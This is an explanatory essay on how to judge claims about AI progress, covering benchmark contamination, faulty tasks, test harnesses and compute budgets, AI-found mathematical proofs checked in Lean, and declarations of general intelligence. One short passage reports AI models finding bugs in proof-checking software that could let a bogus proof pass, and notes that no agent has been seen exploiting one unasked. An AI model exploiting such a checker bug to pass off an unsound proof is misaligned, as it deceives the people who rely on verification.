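Models improved so quickly on GDPval that the test can record little further progress. The same has happened to many benchmarks, and laboratories now sometimes announce that a model has solved one. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, Astra "saturates" two of the hardest tests then in use. It scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, and 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

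A near-perfect score can mean less than it seems to. The model's training data may have included the answers, or the test may contain faulty questions. The software around the model, the number of attempts and the money spent can all change the score, and the company announcing the score may have run the test itself. Models can have similar scores at the top of a leaderboard without having mastered the skill the benchmark is named after.

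### Remembered answers and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of programming ability soon after OpenAI published it in August 2024. It contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the unfixed code, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting results, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

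One reason was contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. The tasks come from public code, which developers also use to train their models. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

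Memory also seems to have raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter that the description never mentions, and the model's reasoning shows it recalling that parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. A rise of that size is therefore no longer good evidence that models had become better programmers, although memory may not explain it.

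The other reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). One hidden test, for example, calls a function by a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But if 82 of the 500 tasks are practically unsolvable without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it can hardly score above 84 percent. A plateau at 81 percent is therefore weak evidence about the limits of the models.

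OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the new test's tasks were broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in which ones people trust, but it published examples of the faults that other programmers can check.

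Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws. The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath with expert mathematicians, and in June 2026 it replaced the original 350 problems with a corrected version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, so 42 percent of the original set had errors. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. Unlike contamination, which inflates scores, the errors had mostly made models look worse than they were.

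### The money and the attempts

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced results for o3, which it had not yet released, on the first ARC-AGI test. François Chollet designed this test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, scored o3 on 100 unpublished tasks. Its report, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gives two results:

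| | Score | Samples per task | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the leaderboard's spending limit | 75.7% | 6 | $26 |
| With about 172 times the computing power | 87.5% | 1,024 | $4,560 |

The best earlier GPT model had scored 5 percent, so both of o3's scores were a large advance, and ARC Prize called o3 a breakthrough. But a person would do the same tasks for about $5 each. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75 percent of the public practice tasks, which was legitimate because those tasks exist for training. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much the training had helped.

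The model released to customers in April 2025 was a different one that used less computing power per answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that this model scored 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82 percent of those right. ARC Prize left the 82 percent figure off its leaderboard because too many answers were missing, and said it was probably too high because the answers that came back first were more often correct.

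Repeated attempts can make an unreliable model look like a capable one. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.9³²) of solving it at least once in 32 tries. Both numbers are useful, since a model that sometimes finds the answer may soon find it every time, but only the first measures how reliable the model is now.

Epoch AI separated official results from further attempts when it tested models on 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Astra's official score as 2 of 68 (3 percent), with one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem. Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups raised Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 in computing, about 11 times as much as the official run. Epoch AI published the extra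 solutions but did not change the score.

### The software around the model

The two results that OpenAI and ARC Prize published for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points, mainly because of the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts during a test.

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays simple two-dimensional games without instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Every leading model scored below 1 percent when the test came out earlier in 2026, according to Buntz (2026) in Research & Development World. By July 24 the record was 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

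Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed its models' poor results to the official harness. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol was in effect working out the game from scratch each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them off, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

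ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on unpublished games. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score for each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

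Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the effort setting. It did better at the lowest setting in a harness that preserved its reasoning than at the highest setting in the standard harness, which did not. The best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

The higher figure better measures whether Astra can play these games, because a person remembers what they were thinking a move ago and OpenAI's own products also preserve reasoning. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings create "a potential parity issue", but that he would accept them if companies clearly reported the settings and the cost.

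OpenAI mentioned the harness only in a footnote to its Astra announcement. Its results table also set Astra's 99.9 percent beside Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the official harness. Comparing both models in the official harness would have shown a rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. With the same two settings, Sol had reached only 38.3 percent on the public games, so most of Astra's lead over Sol came from the model.

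### Who ran the test

At the same December 2024 event, OpenAI said that o3 had solved just over 25 percent of FrontierMath, on which earlier models had scored below 2 percent. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, attributed the score to "aggressive test-time compute" settings, in a remark that BusinessGhana reprinted. OpenAI ran this test itself, unlike the ARC-AGI test.

On April 18, 2025, Epoch AI published its own result for the released o3, which was about 10 percent, 15 points below OpenAI's 25 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI 290, which gives the gap a standard error of about 3.7 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing power or an easier selection of problems. The released model was also different from the December one. None of this shows that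 the 25 percent was false, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it because the company never released the earlier model.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems did not know this. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. The Decoder reported that the only safeguard against OpenAI training on this material was a verbal agreement.

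Secret problems make it possible to check whether such access helped, but OpenAI had no comparable check to offer in December 2024. In a later test of its GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, the company had the solutions to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved eight problems in two runs, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. Eight problems are too few to be conclusive, but a model that relied on leaked solutions would have done better on the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

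### Whether the top scores can still be told apart

The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues measures how close together the best scores are, but not how near they are to the ceiling. It takes five steps to calculate:

1. Take the scores of the five best models, as fractions. Call the highest s₁ and the fifth s₅.
2. Choose an effective sample size, m. The default is the square root of the number of questions.
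3. Calculate the standard error of the gap between the two scores: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ m].
4. Divide the gap by its standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE.
5. The index is e^(−R²). It equals 1 if the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

An index from 0.01 to 0.3 counts as low saturation, 0.7 or more as high, and 0.9 or more as very high.

Suppose the best model scores 0.92 on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 0.89. The result depends almost entirely on step 2.

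| | Default effective sample (20) | All questions count (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 0.093 | 0.021 |
| R | 0.32 | 1.45 |
| Index | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Label | Very high saturation | Low saturation |

Akhtar and colleagues take the square root of the number of questions because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. But this default treats large differences as noise. With an effective sample of 20, two such scores would have to differ by about 18 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

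Counting all 400 questions makes the index "low", even though a gap of 1.45 standard errors is too small to be significant at the usual 95 percent level. A gap that just reaches that level gives an index of 0.02. So a "low" label does not mean that a test can separate the top models, and R is a better guide to whether it can.

The study applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, 14 of them very high. Counting every question instead of using the default can only lower the index, and when the researchers did so, only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks kept their label. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for declaring that any one of them is finished.

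Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those over five years old, although this trend alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula, in which more questions reduce the standard error and therefore the index.

The study also found no sign that keeping test questions private delays saturation. This is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect a delay if one existed. Even the strongest possible result, with none of the four saturated, would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time at the overall saturation rate of 29 in 60. Private questions may still prevent contamination, which is a separate problem from saturation, since models can bunch together at the top of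 a test because they have all become good at it.

### Saturation and mastery

Applying the index to scores from September 2026 shows how much saturation and mastery can differ. The first three rows use the five models for which OpenAI's announcement gives scores on all three tests, and the last row uses Epoch AI's run on unsolved problems.

| Benchmark | Highest and fifth score | Index (default) | Index (all questions) |
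|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5%, 97.5% | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0%, 89.2% | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (corrected version) | 97.6%, 73.2% | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 2.9%, 0% | 0.78 | 0.13 |

ARC-AGI-1 is saturated on either calculation, and the models have also clearly mastered it. When Akhtar and colleagues collected their data, they could still cite ARC-AGI as a carefully made test that was not yet saturated.

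Tier 4 was not saturated, although OpenAI used that word. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems, while the fifth model solved 30, so scores on the test still differed between models. The same was true of ARC-AGI-3, where one model scored near the maximum and the next scored far lower. In both cases, the accurate claim was that Astra had nearly mastered the test.

FrontierMath Erdős gets a high index by default, even though no model solved more than 3 percent of it, because four models with no correct answers and one with two are hard to rank. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and it means that an index reported without the scores can mislead.

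A system can master a test without mastering the skill the test is named after. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and a benchmark only estimates this. Astra solved nearly all of the Tier 4 problems, whose answers are known, but 3 percent of the unsolved problems. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Astra, because the unsolved problems also required a proof that a computer could check, and writing one can be a large project. Still, Astra's 98 percent on FrontierMath clearly did not mean that it could do 98 percent of research mathematics.

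### When a premature claim comes true

Progress on FrontierMath was faster than its makers expected. When GPT-5.4 Pro held the record with 50 percent, they expected saturation in "the next year or two", according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 87 percent on the main set and 88 percent on Tier 4, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported. Corrections to the problems explain part of the rise. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a newsletter it had already published in May, titled "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks". OpenAI no longer reports results on SWE-bench Verified, which is absent from the coding results for Astra.

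Both of the December 2024 claims about o3 led people to expect a product with those abilities, and both expectations were met later. For ARC-AGI-1, a fair criterion is that a publicly available model scores 85 percent, the contest's threshold for its grand prize. In April 2025 the strongest public model that ARC Prize had tested scored 53 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent in July 2026, and another model may have passed 85 percent earlier. For FrontierMath, the criterion is 25 percent in an independent test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro met it in late 2025, when it scored 38 percent in a test run by Epoch AI. The comparison is fair because Epoch AI used the original problems, and models score higher on the corrected version.

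| Announcement | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | An unreleased model scored 87.5% with very heavy computing: accurate | A model people can use scores 85%: premature by 4 to 19 months |
| o3 on FrontierMath, December 2024 | An unreleased model scored just over 25% in OpenAI's own test: accurate, with low confidence | A model people can use scores 25% in an independent test: premature by 4 to 12 months |
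| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | Scored 99.9% with its reasoning preserved: accurate | Learns such games as efficiently as typical people: accurate |

The last verdict is based on ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public. On 96 percent of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level when its reasoning was preserved. ARC Prize did not treat this as proof of the much broader claim that Astra has general intelligence.

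An announcement that was premature when it was made remains premature even if later models cross the threshold. A customer who bought access to o3 in April 2025 because of the December figures got a model that solved about half of the ARC-AGI puzzles and a tenth of the FrontierMath problems. Later success does provide a crossing date, which lets us measure how early the announcement was. The lag was less than two years for o3, compared with at least four decades for the translation machine of 1954. People who dismissed o3's scores as a stunt achieved with computing power were right about the product they could buy that spring, but they would have been badly wrong about the following year's models.

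## How to judge a claim that AI solved an open problem in mathematics

In October 1996 a computer program answered a question that had defeated mathematicians for more than sixty years. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the rules that govern "and", "or" and "not". With + for "or" and n for "not", the equations are:

- x + y = y + x
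- (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
- n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Every Boolean algebra obeys the three axioms of a Robbins algebra, but nobody knew whether any other algebra did. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave the problem to EQP, a program that derives new equations from old ones. After about eight days, it found a proof that no other algebra does.

Four questions help in judging such a claim:

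1. Is the statement that the machine proved the one that was open?
2. Had somebody already proved it?
3. Is the proof correct?
4. How much did people contribute?

EQP does well on the first three tests. Robbins's question was too short to misstate, and experts such as Alfred Tarski had worked on it, so a forgotten solution was unlikely. The proof was short enough for others to check line by line. But people did contribute to the result. Steve Winker had shown years earlier that proving a simpler condition would settle the question, and EQP proved that condition. In December the New York Times credited computers with a flash of reasoning power, which overstated the abilities of a program that could only manipulate equations. A machine didn't find the ideas for an important new proof until 29 years later.

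### Ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered through his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

*Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a paper that solved the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. The Decoder reported that Bloom objected right away. By October 20, Weil's post had disappeared and OpenAI staff had apologised.

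The literature search was still impressive. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University asked ChatGPT about problem 339, then worked with Mark Sellke of OpenAI to find solutions to nine more. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the model found the answer on the first try, from a screenshot. The solution to problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that does not mention Erdős and uses different terms to prove a more general theorem.

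Even specialists can mistake an old result for a new one. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* also describes how Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked the model a question about error-correcting codes. It gave them an elegant proof of half the answer, and they proved the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof of its half was the same as his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro afresh, it found Alon's paper. A separate literature search in a new session is therefore an easy precaution. Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao now post literature searches that found nothing on the Erdős website, as weak evidence that no published solution exists.

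### What AI has since proved on the list

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes another mistaken claim. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price got a language model to solve problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had already resolved it in a 1977 paper.

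By January 4, 2026, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Tao said AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", though similar results with similar proofs already existed. If one new solution is enough to justify OpenAI's October claim, the company made it less than three months too early. AI had solved ten problems by about May. Google DeepMind reported four new solutions in January and nine more in May.

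DeepMind's figures are useful because they include the failures. In January its researchers tried about 700 problems and found four new solutions, along with nine forgotten ones already in the literature. The May team tried 353 problems and solved 2.5 percent of them, at a few hundred dollars per problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom draw on a lecture by Tao to list what announcements usually omit: the failed attempts, the cost, the extent of human guidance, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

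On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced the first AI proof of historical importance. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using a distant branch of number theory. Nine leading mathematicians had checked the proof before the announcement and wrote a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

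In August, OpenAI announced solutions to three more Erdős problems. The problems vary so much in difficulty that the number solved is not very informative. Bloom roughly estimated that month, in a figure published by Epoch AI, that AI had solved three to five of the significant ones.

### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems for school students, and the organisers already know the answers. Solving them shows that a machine can write proofs, but not that it can find results mathematicians don't already have. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. That was the cut-off for a gold medal, which about one contestant in nine won. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes this as matching the world's best high schoolers, which slightly overstates the result,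 because five students got full marks.

The Olympiad's own graders marked DeepMind's answers, so its score was official. OpenAI's score was unofficial but also credible, because OpenAI recruited three former medallists who had to agree on every mark, and published the proofs for others to check.

OpenAI announced its score on July 19, two days before DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that the Olympiad's board had asked laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause. OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked it only to wait for the closing ceremony, which it had done. The dispute was about courtesy and publicity, and does not affect the score.

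### What a computer-checked proof settles

Human graders can check six proofs in a few days, but proofs of research results can run to hundreds of pages. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Lean, the software used for all the 2026 proofs below, relies on a small program called the kernel, which must accept every step.

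A valid Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what the announcement says. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious way of writing this in Lean is wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the faulty version as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it. It is more dangerous to write a statement that is easier to prove than the real one, because a machine can then prove it and appear to have succeeded.

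OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code attached. Xena counts 290 theorems that come with code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" could easily assume so. Three of the papers without code have been retracted because of a sign error.

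The same gap appears in the six papers on four-dimensional spheres that OpenAI posted in December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture, while the papers claim infinitely many. One counterexample disproves the conjecture, so the main claim is sound, but the claim of infinitely many needs other evidence.

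The checking software can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug its developers have since fixed. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) reports that discoveries of such bugs spiked briefly in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked to. The usual remedy is to run the proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

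A Lean proof doesn't show that a theorem is new. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had proved in the 1990s. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem in Lean, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The achievement was translating the proof into Lean, and Anthropic announced it that way.

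### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof in Lean that it can. About 10,000 AI agents had found the argument in 88 hours, and turning it into Lean took another 17. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* quotes OpenAI's estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

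OpenAI's solution applies a smooth outside force to the fluid, which may disappoint readers who expected the fluid to blow up unaided. The official problem lists four statements, A to D, and C and D allow such a force. OpenAI proved both. Its claim to have resolved the problem is accurate because the proof meets the criterion the Clay Institute wrote 26 years earlier.

The forced approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who saw that the often-overlooked force might be enough to make the equations break down, according to Scientific American. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been developing the approach privately with the help of language models. By August 15 they had a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI began its own effort on September 1 after hearing a rumour that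 turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

Buckmaster objected that OpenAI had taken up the forced approach only after hearing of this work, and asked whether the company had trained its model on drafts entered into its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication. It says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. It also acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the forced Euler problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identifies the central issue as whether researchers can safely use an AI laboratory's tools on unpublished work.

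A proof checker such as Lean can't determine whether a proof is original, because a copied proof passes the same checks. OpenAI's own account shows that people influenced the search by assigning different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moving agents to Navier–Stokes once the Euler problem was solved, and passing useful ideas between groups. The rumour that the problem had just been solved may also have helped by giving the team good reason to spend heavily on it.

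On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations. Both proofs have computer-checkable versions, and Terence Tao described the results in a blog post that month. Anyone who counts only the unforced problem can therefore date its solution to ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

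### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct after four checks:

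- **The statement.** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, where experts had vetted it.
- **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- **The logic.** Several checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

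The first check was unusually strong. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before, so nobody could have written it to fit Alpöge's proof. The company Axiom recently announced that it had proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but the formal statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the crucial ones.

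Mathematicians knew that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was correct long before they understood it. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) independently confirmed the result on November 21, and five days later confirmed a version that Anthropic staff and Claude had cut to about 76,000 lines. But Rubinstein's 265-page explanation depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. How Alpöge and Claude divided the work is only roughly known. Alpöge describes choosing the approach and guiding it to the right setting, after which Claude got far ahead.

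### How long the verdicts took

| Announcement | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Time until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | Three equations define Boolean algebra: accurate | Computers find the ideas for important proofs: premature by about 29 years | Within about two months |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Scored 35 of 42: accurate | Solves contest problems like a gold medallist: accurate | None for DeepMind, whose score was official |
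| Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | Found published answers to ten problems listed as open: accurate | Solved ten open problems: premature by about 7 months | Days |
| OpenAI on Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Blowup under a smooth force: accurate | Resolves the Millennium Prize problem: accurate | At most a month |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, November 2026 | Blowup without a force: accurate | Fluid equations can break down unaided: accurate | Checkable at release |
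| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Lean proof of the standard statement: accurate | The hypothesis is true: accurate | One day |

The one-month figure for Navier–Stokes is an upper limit. Quanta Magazine reported on the first day that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence, though further scrutiny was still to come. By October 9, Hales was listing forced blowup among the theorems with formal proofs.

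Without a tool like Lean, checking a proof can take years. In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After some four years the referees said they were 99 percent certain of it, and he then led a project to write a formal proof, which finished in 2014. Referees have to understand an argument before they can vouch for it, and only a few people may be qualified. People can check a Lean proof without understanding it, so dozens of people with large enough computers could test the Riemann proof on the same day. The slow part, writing the formal proof, was also finished before anything was announced.

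Even a promising argument can remain in doubt without a formal proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a separate 940-page manuscript on the same problem by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who says it is far from ready.

The Erdős claim was refuted within days, without a proof checker, because the results weren't new. Finding an old paper can take years, but once someone has found it, anyone can read it and see that the problem was already solved. There is no such quick test for who deserves credit. In early December the Clay Institute had still not decided who, if anyone, should receive the $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

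## How to judge a declaration of general intelligence

There is no agreed statement of general intelligence to check a claim against, as there was for the mathematicians who checked the proofs of 2026. Researchers have nevertheless made claims in that direction since the 1950s. On November 14, 1957, the economist Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create." The speech appeared in print as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

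Simon and his co-author, Allen Newell, had some grounds for this. In 1956 they and J. C. Shaw had built the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. One of its proofs was more elegant than theirs. The three researchers wrote up this proof with the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* did not publish the paper.

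Simon and Newell's sentence is in the present tense, so it is an announcement. In the next sentence, they forecast that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They were therefore claiming that machines could think, but conceding that machines could not yet handle the full human range of problems. The dispute that followed was about their forecasts, which included a computer chess champion within ten years. Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) summarised the mathematician Richard Bellman's opinion of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

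Read narrowly, Simon and Newell's claim was that a program had found a new proof, and one had done so about a year earlier. Their claim that machines think cannot be settled, because they did not say what would count as thinking.

### The declarations since 2023

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to a little-noticed 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same term in 2001, when researchers needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities.

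In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which called GPT-4's performance strikingly close to human level. Microsoft was the largest investor in OpenAI, which developed GPT-4. The researchers tested the model on problems from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, and concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an early and still incomplete AGI. They admitted that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal.

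Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford dropped most of the hedging that October in their *Noema* essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They based their argument on breadth, since earlier programs did one task, whereas the new models could discuss almost any subject, in many languages, and follow instructions for tasks that nobody had trained them to do. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine which people now recognise as a general-purpose computer even though later ones were far better.

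In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* commentary that AI already had human-level intelligence. They relied partly on the Turing test result described earlier and partly on rejecting requirements they thought unfair. In their view, a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, know everything, resemble a human or outperform every expert, since no person does all of that either.

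The declarations that reached the largest audience followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from The New Stack that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

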